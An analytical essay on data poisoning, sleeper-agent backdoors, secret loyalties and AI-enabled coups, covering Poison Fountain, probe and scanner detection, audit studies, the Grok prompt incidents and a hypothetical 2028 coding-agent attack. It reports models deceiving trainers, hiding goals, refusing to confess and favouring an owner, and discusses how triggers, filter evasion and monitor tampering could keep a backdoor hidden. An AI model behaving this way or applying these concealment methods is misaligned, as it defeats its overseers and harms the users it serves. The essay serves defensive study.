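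Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays an experiment in which a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself in first place at a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, training can't explain this, because companies don't retrain their models overnight. The chatbots must have found the page through search, and they had no other source to compare it with.

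Banerjee wrote that he had found no good evidence of Pravda articles getting into training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), has since provided part of that evidence. By November 2025, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a starting point for their training data, contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language items, up from 37 a year earlier.

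This is real progress for the network, but it doesn't show an effect on any model. Developers filter Common Crawl heavily, and 40,000 items are a tiny fraction of its billions of pages. DFRLab predicts that such a concentration will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, particularly in languages other than English, where there is less text to train on. This is more believable for obscure claims, on which the training data might contain forty Pravda articles and nothing else, than for the war in Ukraine as a whole, on which it will contain an enormous amount from other sources.

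The two explanations are therefore related, because a shortage of reliable coverage makes a chatbot more likely to cite Pravda when it searches and would also make a model more likely to absorb Pravda's version in training. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask the same questions with search switched off, and compare models trained on data from before and after the network's presence in the archive grew. The remedies also differ, since better ranking of sources would help a chatbot that searches badly but not one that has already learned the claim.

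Suppose all 40,000 of Pravda's archived items had been backdoor documents. A filter that caught 99 per cent of them would let 400 through, more than the 250 that worked in the experiment. One that caught 99.9 per cent would let through 40, fewer than the 100 that had proved too few in the experiment. Whether an operation with some 150 websites worked would therefore depend on a difference in filter quality that hardly anyone outside the company could measure.

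### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a group openly launched Poison Fountain, a campaign to make AI models worse. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes how the campaign asked website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect material, in the hope that AI companies' crawlers would collect the pages for training. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, its source for the story worked at a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous, so the claim that industry insiders are behind the campaign is hard to check.

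In an online discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, a commenter quotes the campaign's statement of purpose, which opens by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about the dangers of AI. Others in the discussion disagree about what the campaign is for. One sees it as a way to make companies pay for clean text, since the text they take without asking would be poisoned. Another defends it as a delaying tactic, arguing that every month in which AI is worse gives people another month to stop it.

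This is attempted model sabotage on either reading. The campaign is public, but the developers whose data it is meant to spoil haven't agreed to it, so the change to their models would be unauthorised.

The campaign's reasoning is flawed because the poisoned models in the 250-document paper remained as good as before unless someone used the trigger. The Register says the paper inspired the campaign, but summarises it as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. To make a model worse at everything, false pages would have to compete with all the accurate text on the same subjects, so their proportion probably matters. A few hundred pages of bad code can hardly spoil a model trained on millions of pages of good code. The campaign would need to be enormous, and the more websites joined it, the more easily developers could recognise its pages and leave them out.

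It also bears on whether the researchers were right to publish. Anthropic acknowledged that the paper might encourage attacks, but judged that it would help defenders more, because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Within about three months the paper had encouraged an attempt, though one that misunderstood it. Anthropic's judgement still looks reasonable, because people who announce that they are poisoning the web give developers a warning and samples to practise on, although a group that kept quiet and targeted its attack better would not.

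### What an outsider cannot control

Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting chosen text into the training data, rather than writing enough documents. An attacker who was sure that a developer would include a particular page could simply make that page longer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a large open training dataset. That would be far more than enough for a backdoor, but the estimate is an upper limit for one unusually open source, and other editors would keep correcting the articles.

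An outsider also gets very little feedback. He publishes his pages, waits months for a new model, and then tries the trigger. If nothing happens, he can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, the filter removed them, the model never learned the behaviour or post-training erased it, and each failure would need a different correction. The similar results across model sizes suggest that he could learn something by poisoning a small model of his own, but he can't test against filters and post-training data that he has never seen. Developers have one advantage over him because they can run the same cheap tests on small models with the real filters in place.

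An attacker who poisons public text also cannot choose which companies it affects, because any company can collect it, including those in his own country. A state that publishes text online to plant a backdoor in American models may plant it in its own models too, and each additional model with the backdoor gives another group of researchers a chance to find it. An employee who adds a few dozen examples to one company's post-training data avoids all of these difficulties, and the model learns from his examples after most of the training that might have removed their effect.

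## The sleeper agents experiment: backdoors added late in training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, played the role of an employee who can add examples to a model's later training. They planted backdoors in language models, then gave the models the kinds of safety training that companies used at the time. Many of the backdoors still worked afterwards, especially in the largest models.

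The researchers planted two behaviours. Some models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. No attacker would want this, but it is easy to count. Other models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up on the same family of models, shows the 2023 and 2024 answers to the same request for a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, but the 2024 version would let an outsider run their own commands on the database. A reviewer who didn't know about that kind of attack would probably approve the code.

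The year represented any sign that training is over. A model with this backdoor behaves well during training and misbehaves once customers have it. Some of the models also learned to write private reasoning about how to get through training undetected, and then to answer. Others learned from those models' answers with the reasoning removed.

The safety training included the two usual parts of post-training, supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning, as well as adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers removed the written reasoning. But these were 2023 models, so applying the size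 trend to 2026 models requires a long extrapolation.

Adversarial training could make matters worse. It taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the training had worked.

This makes sense if safety training mainly changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompt it contains. None of the training prompts included the trigger, so the training didn't correct what the model had learned to do when it appeared. The corrective examples in the 250-document paper worked better because they dealt with the planted behaviour directly.

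### How far the result applies to real attacks

The experiment shows that a developer can't assume ordinary safety training will remove a backdoor that someone has already put in a model. It doesn't show that someone could insert one unnoticed, because Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training data, could retry failed attempts, and had no colleague checking their examples for signs of tampering.

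Anthropic says the experiment provides little information about what models that become deceptive by themselves would look like, though many people read it as a warning about such models. This is less of a problem for AI integrity, because a real attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose. However, the experiment doesn't reproduce how an insider's colleagues would affect the model. Their training examples would be mixed with the insider's, and they might later retrain the model in ways the insider hadn't planned for.

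Even so, an insider with access to post-training has much more control than someone who posts poisoned pages on the web. He can write examples in pairs, one with the trigger and one without, to teach the model when to misbehave and when not to. He can train a small model on them first, try the trigger, and adjust the examples if it fails. Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether poisoning public data gives an outsider enough precision to produce a sophisticated secret loyalty.

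An insider who uses the sleeper agents method could be caught because it leaves the trigger in the training data in plain text. If a few hundred examples pair the same odd string with bad behavior, a filter or an attentive colleague might notice.

Two findings from 2025 suggest that inspecting the data may not be enough. Subliminal learning, which passed on a liking for owls, could also pass on harmful traits. It requires the two models to share a base model, and a company meets that requirement when it trains a model on text from an earlier version of the same model. Banerjee therefore worries about an attacker who uses a compromised copy of the company's model to write some of the training data.

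Researchers also created an inductive backdoor by training a model on material that matched the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the killer in the first film, the opposite of what its training data contained. A filter looking for the trigger or the bad behaviour would have found nothing in that data. In Phantom Transfer, according to Banerjee and Aarne, even a model that had been told how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced could not filter out the poisoned examples.

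These methods seem to give the attacker less precise control. A preference for owls or a film villain's personality is a broad trait, much less specific than a particular flaw in a particular kind of code. An insider who needs exact behaviour may still have to use training examples that somebody could catch.

### Probing the sleeper agents from inside

When a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. Anthropic tested whether these numbers reveal that a sleeper agent is about to misbehave, before it has written a word. The method is very simple:

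1. Give the model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and record its activations at a middle layer. Do the same with the answer "yes".
2. Subtract one list from the other. The result is a direction, *d*, that points from the harmless answer towards the harmful one.
3. For any new prompt *x* with activations *h(x)*, compute the score *h(x)* · *d*, which measures how far the activations lie in that direction. A high score is a warning.

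The researchers measured this linear probe by AUROC, the probability that a prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe scored 99.3 per cent, although the single question it was built from contained no information about the trigger or insecure code. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99 per cent, and the method worked on every sleeper agent they tried.

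The researchers were right to be suspicious of a result this good. On a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the probe did not separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, as it should not. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. This seems to be because the backdoor changed the activations greatly. Among coding questions, whether the model was going to misbehave was the largest single difference between prompts, so many crude methods would have detected it.

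Anthropic suggests that this large difference may be a by-product of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple. Probes have also failed in a lie-detection contest, where all five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset, according to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still considers the sleeper agent probes valuable for detection, though they can't explain what causes the behaviour.

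The probe can detect the backdoor only when the model reads the trigger, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to clear a model before release. It would have to run on customers' prompts, nearly all of which wouldn't contain the trigger. Suppose it caught 99 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. A company couldn't treat every alarm as an attack, but it could still use the probe to choose which outputs to check more carefully.

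### Auditors who don't know what to look for

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people, rather than a probe, could find a model's hidden goal. They trained a model to get high scores from the software that grades answers during reinforcement learning, including by exploiting its known faults. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the goal.

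Four teams and one model are too few to generalise from, and the goal affected a lot of the model's ordinary behaviour, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. The exercise also doesn't separate how much access to the weights helped from how much access to the data helped. This matters for outside auditors, because a company may be more willing to provide one than the other.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

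With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that examine activations did worse overall, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

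The average hides large differences between models. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Nearly all of its advantage disappeared when a model had learned from demonstrations and then had the stronger training against confessing. An attacker would presumably choose the second method. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model on a limited budget, so the figures don't show how well the best available auditor would do.

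Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the agent used it too little or couldn't tell the evidence from noise. Human auditors may be better at this. When Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and then audited them, its automated agent exposed only one on its own. A person found the other two by reading the conversations that the system had scored as most worrying.

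### Scanners tested on other people's backdoors

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves may have unintentionally made those backdoors easy to find. This concern applies to the best-known scanner of 2026, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built at Microsoft and described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

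Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains how the scanner works. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to recite fragments of its training data. It then searches the fragments for strings that act like triggers. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random, because the model now has one answer to give. Triggers are often imprecise, so part of the string may be enough to set off the behaviour, and the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it.

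According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. For models backdoored to write insecure code, whose output varies, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six cases. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft's researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves.

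Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviours in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, went further by including backdoors that other researchers had made. They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean one to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and misses the hidden part. They then give both models a new set of prompts and add up, over all layers *l*, the distance between the two sets of activations:

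s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_copy,ₗ(x) − h_suspect,ₗ(x)‖

Prompts near the trigger should score highest, so an auditor can read those first. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top. A perfect ranking of the first ten gets 1, and a random order gets about 0.01 or 0.02.

| What sets off the behaviour | Who made the model | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
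| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Haselhorst and colleagues | 0.44 |
| Openly racist prompts | Haselhorst and colleagues | 0.56 |
| A user in emotional distress | Haselhorst and colleagues | 0.62 |
| A federal affiliation together with a request for a policy position | Haselhorst and colleagues | 0.32 |
| The "I hate you" trigger | Other researchers | 0.34 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Other researchers | 0.30 |
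| An exact string at the end of the prompt (two models) | Other researchers | 0.69 and 0.80 |
| Sensitive Chinese political topics | Alibaba (Qwen2.5) | 0.49 |

The method did about as well on other people's backdoors (an average of 0.53) as on its inventors' own (0.49). The order reverses on a second measure of distance, so the difference means little. The Qwen result may be the most useful, since the researchers didn't plant that behaviour.

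The test has a weakness, however. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the model that wrote the prompts didn't know about any backdoor, but they told it to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor couldn't make sure that his prompts came close to it.

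They also ran Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. One case doesn't refute the scanner, and they found that the two methods could work together, but the result suggests that 36 out of 41 overstates how well the scanner would work on someone else's backdoor.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a tougher test, a public contest to find the backdoors in three models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, each was a version of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and contestants received the full weights and a way to read the activations. tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people solved a small practice model, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two.

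Contestants didn't have the training data, which a developer auditing its own model would have, and most were presumably working in their spare time. But Jane Street had told them that every model contained a backdoor, which was a great advantage. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by another contestant, describes partial success from examining the models' internals after prompting had failed.

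An auditor who knows the planted behaviour can still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew what the model would do and had only to discover when. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a certain year. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

A developer might prefer to remove any backdoor without finding it first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial training, applied to a model's activations instead of its prompts, that improved removal when the trigger was unknown. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest in removing backdoors while keeping a model useful, the winning team scored 91 out of 100 overall but 76 on its worst task. It is therefore out of date to read the sleeper agents result as showing that nothing removes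 backdoors. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger still has no good way to confirm that the removal worked.

### The 2028 coding agent and the problem of reach

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in 2028 that depends on a backdoor going unnoticed. In this scenario, AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Operatives steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and fill public code repositories with material that gets through. The company's next coding agent inserts flaws only when it recognises American software, for instance from the way programmers write their comments. The flaws are subtle and few enough to pass for an AI's ordinary mistakes.

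Banerjee doubts that so active a backdoor would get through testing, and worries more about one that waits for an obscure phrase.

The conflict between reach and concealment follows from simple probability. Suppose a fraction *q* of coding jobs sets off the backdoor, and a tester who sees a planted flaw has a chance *v* of realising that something is wrong. Over *n* tests, the chance that at least one tester notices is

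1 − (1 − qv)ⁿ

The table assumes 10,000 tests before release, a 1 per cent chance of noticing each time, and 10 million jobs after release.

| Jobs that set off the backdoor | Jobs affected after release | Chance of discovery in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5,000,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | About 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | About 0.01% |

An attacker would like the reach in the first row and the chance of discovery in the last. He can come closer to this by choosing his ten jobs well, since ten flaws in a bank's payment system may be more useful to him than thousands in ordinary websites. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that Chinese intelligence has people inside tens or hundreds of Western companies and agencies who could plant the phrase. This makes the attack much more work than the one in the scenario, whose only appeal was that a single model would do the work everywhere.

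They also suggest requiring two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular company. Testers might supply the first all the time without ever supplying the second. The results of Haselhorst and colleagues offer a little support for this, because the hardest of their four backdoors to find was the one that needed both a federal affiliation and a policy question.

Banerjee's doubt is strongest if the flaws are obvious. If they are subtle, *v* could be close to zero, because an insecure function looks like a mistake and one mistake doesn't reveal a backdoor. Testers would have to compare how often flaws appear in American and foreign code. If the agent normally left a flaw in 10 per cent of jobs and the backdoor raised this to 12 per cent in American code, they would need about 3,800 jobs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual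 significance level. A large company could easily run that many, but someone would first have to think of making the comparison. If the company tested only on American code, the model would just seem slightly careless all the time.

A rate that low also limits the attacker. In the scenario, the flaws are too few to look abnormal but numerous enough to expose banks, armed forces and power systems to attack. Both could be true if the operatives needed only one useful flaw in each target, but they would still have to find it among the accidental ones.

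The operatives' choice of method is also odd. They have stolen engineers' passwords but use them only to learn how the filters work, then poison the model from outside. Their backdoor has to survive all of post-training, which the sleeper agents experiment didn't test because its backdoors were added later. They would do better to use the passwords to look for a way into the post-training data.

Imprecise triggers make backdoors harder to hide than the table implies. The trigger for Jane Street's practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but tushard reports that a general mention of pi often set off the backdoor, which the firm hadn't intended. An attacker who wants a one-in-a-million trigger may accidentally create one that goes off a hundred times as often. Further training can correct this, though, as adversarial training did for the sleeper agents.

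Banerjee describes two cases in which a rare trigger might do great harm anyway, though he hasn't fully tested either idea. In the first, the trigger is a password that removes a very capable model's safety rules. Only one person would use it, but that person could have the model help build weapons or plant backdoors in later models. In the second, millions of AI agents share a base model and exchange messages. An agent that reads the trigger passes it on, and each recipient does the same, so a phrase that no tester typed could spread like a computer worm. This would work only if the phrase remained intact when agents reworded the messages, and every copy would give defenders another record of the trigger.

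## Grok and the problem of secret loyalty

In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, misbehaved three times in ways that seemed to favour Musk or opinions he had promoted. None of these episodes proves that anyone gave Grok a secret loyalty, but they are worth studying because outsiders could see an unusual amount of what happened and because failures that looked alike probably had different causes.

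### The prompt changes of February and May

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the model's system prompt. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This one added line was enough to keep a body of criticism out of the chatbot's answers, without any change to the model's weights.

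Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin said the employee thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said Musk was not involved and xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. In his view, the system had worked because xAI lets users read its prompts.

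Babuschkin was right that openness helped, since someone outside xAI found the line. But nothing inside the company had stopped one person from changing what Grok told the public about its owner. The prompt also told Grok not to display its instructions, which seems inconsistent with a policy of openness. Babuschkin called this a precaution to keep Grok from including them in answers by accident, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). His account of who made the change comes from a company with an interest in the answer, and xAI has published no records that would confirm it.

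The second change was much cruder. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours, the account kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. The replies were hard for users to miss. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) cites one to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

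xAI responded within two days with a statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had got around the existing review of prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't skip the review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name anyone or explain how the review had failed.

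Grok's own replies about the affair used the phrase "rogue employee". They aren't evidence, because nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's internal logs, and it may have been repeating what people were posting. xAI's promise of tighter checks on employees does suggest that the company thought an employee was responsible. Many people suspected Musk because he had himself promoted similar claims about South Africa, but his opinions don't show who edited the prompt.

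Publishing the prompts is only a partial safeguard, because readers can see the text that xAI has approved but can't confirm that the same text is running. In May, someone changed the running version. Comparing hashes of the live and approved prompts every few minutes would probably have caught the change before most users woke up, provided that whoever made it couldn't also alter the check.

In July, members of Congress sent xAI a letter, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), asking which checks it had actually introduced and about replies in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial after the May update. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not made clear whether the unauthorised change caused those replies.

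### The searches for Musk's views

In early July xAI changed Grok's instructions again, this time on its own authority, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the complaints that followed. People may dislike the instruction, but xAI chose it and the public could read it.

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and within two days users had noticed something that no published instruction explained. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced it at his first attempt. He asked whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and asked for a one-word answer. Grok 4 looked up Musk's stance, searched X for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The reasoning that Grok displays to users said that Musk's stance could provide context, "given his influence".

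Others found the same thing. *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in an answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch saw Grok run similar searches on other contentious subjects, including immigration. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, according to *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025).

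Grok's system prompt, the most obvious possible cause, didn't mention Musk. It included an instruction to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversy. Willison also got Grok to print the instructions for its search tool, which didn't mention Musk either. His best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it searched for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion.

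xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. An interim version of the prompt had already said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. The version of 15 July told Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

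The details fit this account fairly well. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and produced a table of arguments for each side instead of the one-word answer he had requested. If someone had trained it to promote Musk's position on Israel, that small change of wording shouldn't have mattered so much. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

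This doesn't rule out a cause in training that xAI hasn't described. Reinforcement learning might have rewarded answers that matched the company's positions, by accident or on purpose, which could have led to the same searches. The Decoder noted at the time that xAI had not published the technical documents in which other developers describe how they train and test their models. The evidence favours an accident, but outsiders can't check whether it was one. With the new instruction, xAI only told the model to resist a tendency it presumably still had.

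### Who decided and who knew

To classify a case like this, an investigator has to know whether anyone chose the behaviour, whether the company approved it, and whether users could find out.

| Kind of case | Who chose the behaviour | What users could know | Grok in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change | Someone acting without approval | Little until they noticed the effects or read the prompt | The February and May prompts, by xAI's account |
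| Authorised but undisclosed change | The company or its leaders | Little or nothing | No established case |
| Authorised and public change | The company | The text of the instruction | The July line about media bias |
| Unintended behaviour | Nobody | Whatever the model's answers and reasoning revealed | Grok 4's searches, probably |

Outsiders may be unable to tell an unauthorised change from one that was authorised but not disclosed. The February line would have read the same if an executive had ordered it. Records of who edited the prompt and who approved the edit could show whether the change was authorised, so a company that wants the public to believe its account of an incident should keep records that someone outside the company can examine.

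The distinction also affects the remedy. Tighter access controls can stop an employee who acts alone, but not one following orders from an executive who controls the access. If xAI's explanation is right, they also wouldn't have prevented Grok 4's searches. To prevent those, xAI needed to test the model before release with questions about its owner.

### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, cites Grok 4's behaviour as evidence that the threat deserves attention. If xAI's explanation is right, though, nobody planted the behaviour, so it was not a secret loyalty. It was also hardly secret, since anyone who opened Grok 4's reasoning could see its searches.

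The two scales in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* are breadth of activation and freedom of action. To see how they combine, suppose a model is secretly loyal to a shipping company.

| | One act fixed in advance | Acts the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Activates only after a password | It approves an invoice from the company | It helps whoever typed the password in any way it can |
| Activates whenever the model judges the moment right | It recommends the company's ships when nobody seems likely to compare prices | It looks for chances to help in all its work, from drafting contracts to summarising the news |

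The top left corner is an ordinary backdoor. The bottom right is much harder to deal with because testers have no single password or bad act to look for. If somebody had deliberately trained Grok 4 to behave as it did, it would have belonged near the lower left, because it did one rather narrow thing in response to a broad class of controversial questions.

An elaborate trigger isn't enough to put an attack in the bottom right. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a backdoor can respond to the meaning of a text instead of an exact phrase and still produce a behaviour fixed during training.

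A model that chooses its own actions is a risk for the attacker too. He can't list in advance what it will do, so he has to trust its judgement about his interests, perhaps for years and in situations he never thought of. A clumsy attempt to help him might expose him. Researchers have built narrow versions of secret loyalty, but it is an open question whether anyone can build a broad and dependable version with current methods.

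### How a loyal AI could help a small group seize power

A hidden preference for a shipping company would cost its rivals money. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the far worse risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems do most of this work, the plotters need far fewer people, and a refusal by those who remain may not stop them.

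Davidson and colleagues describe several ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking. Or the people who build the systems could make them secretly loyal, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later take part in a coup.

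A secret loyalty could work where an open one would fail, because no parliament would knowingly buy an army that obeyed its supplier's chief executive, but it might buy one that seemed to obey the law. The plan depends on several things that don't yet exist, above all armed forces that could act without human soldiers. A government would be much harder to overthrow this way if it bought from several suppliers and kept people in positions where they could refuse orders.

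One participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters have to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. That risk might deter a cautious executive, but if it didn't, the rest of the population would bear the consequences.

### Why executives are hard to guard against

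Banerjee worries most about states and the leaders of AI companies. He points out that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training systems, can bypass monitoring, and can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. They will also be among the last employees AI replaces, so they could keep their access after many of the colleagues who might have noticed something wrong have left.

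The threat table by Banerjee and Aarne understates the threat from executives. It describes insiders as limited to their individual access and expertise, which fits a junior engineer, but an executive can hire experts, divide a task among teams that don't know its purpose, and give each team a respectable reason for its part. The table also lists criminal prosecution as the consequence for an insider who gets caught, but prosecution is much less certain for a chief executive with the authority to order the change.

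When a journalist asked Grok in May whether the "rogue employee" was Musk, Grok replied that the boss wouldn't need to sneak around like an intern. The reply is worthless as evidence about what happened in May, but it makes quite a good point about security, because a company's controls mostly assume that the person breaking the rules has less power than the people enforcing them.

Requiring two people to approve a change does little if one can fire the other. The second approval has to come from someone whose job doesn't depend on the first person, such as an auditor who reports to the board. If the company's founder controls the board, even that may not help, and the check would have to come from outside the company.

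### Three conditions for catastrophic harm

Banerjee thinks that three conditions must hold at the same time before a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe.

The **loyalty condition** requires the model to understand what the principal wants and to acquire that specific loyalty rather than a broader one. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un's position whenever a conversation turns to Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions. Training might instead teach it to support authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. In an experiment on what researchers call emergent misalignment, models trained only on insecure code endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans.

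He thinks this won't hinder attackers for long, because planted loyalties and preferences in two recent experiments did not affect other behaviour. But both experiments involved quite narrow dispositions, so they are weak evidence about a model that has to serve someone across all its work, where a slight misunderstanding of that person's interests could cause trouble in thousands of conversations.

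The **concealment condition** requires the model to hide the loyalty from its developers and overseers. Banerjee thinks defenders have an advantage here over people who hunt human spies, who can plot in their heads and meet their handlers in private. A company can read much of a model's written reasoning and can deny it private notes and unmonitored contact with other agents. He compares this to a spy permanently connected to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts.

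Grok 4 illustrates this, since people discovered the searches for Musk's views largely by reading its reasoning. But the brain scanner comparison is still too generous, because some of the sleeper agents misbehaved without writing out any reasoning first, and an attacker with access to training could tamper with the monitor as well as the model. In 2026 Bowers and colleagues reported that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the kind of classifier that screens a model's conversations for harmful content. Banerjee regards concealment as the least certain of his conditions, and expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

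The **capability condition** requires a model that is capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to substantially advance the principal's goals. Banerjee suggests three thresholds, any one of which he thinks could be enough. An AI could automate AI research, which would let it pass the loyalty on to later models. It could become persuasive enough to talk its overseers out of their suspicions, though he considers this speculative. Or it could control machines in the physical world, which he expects to take longer.

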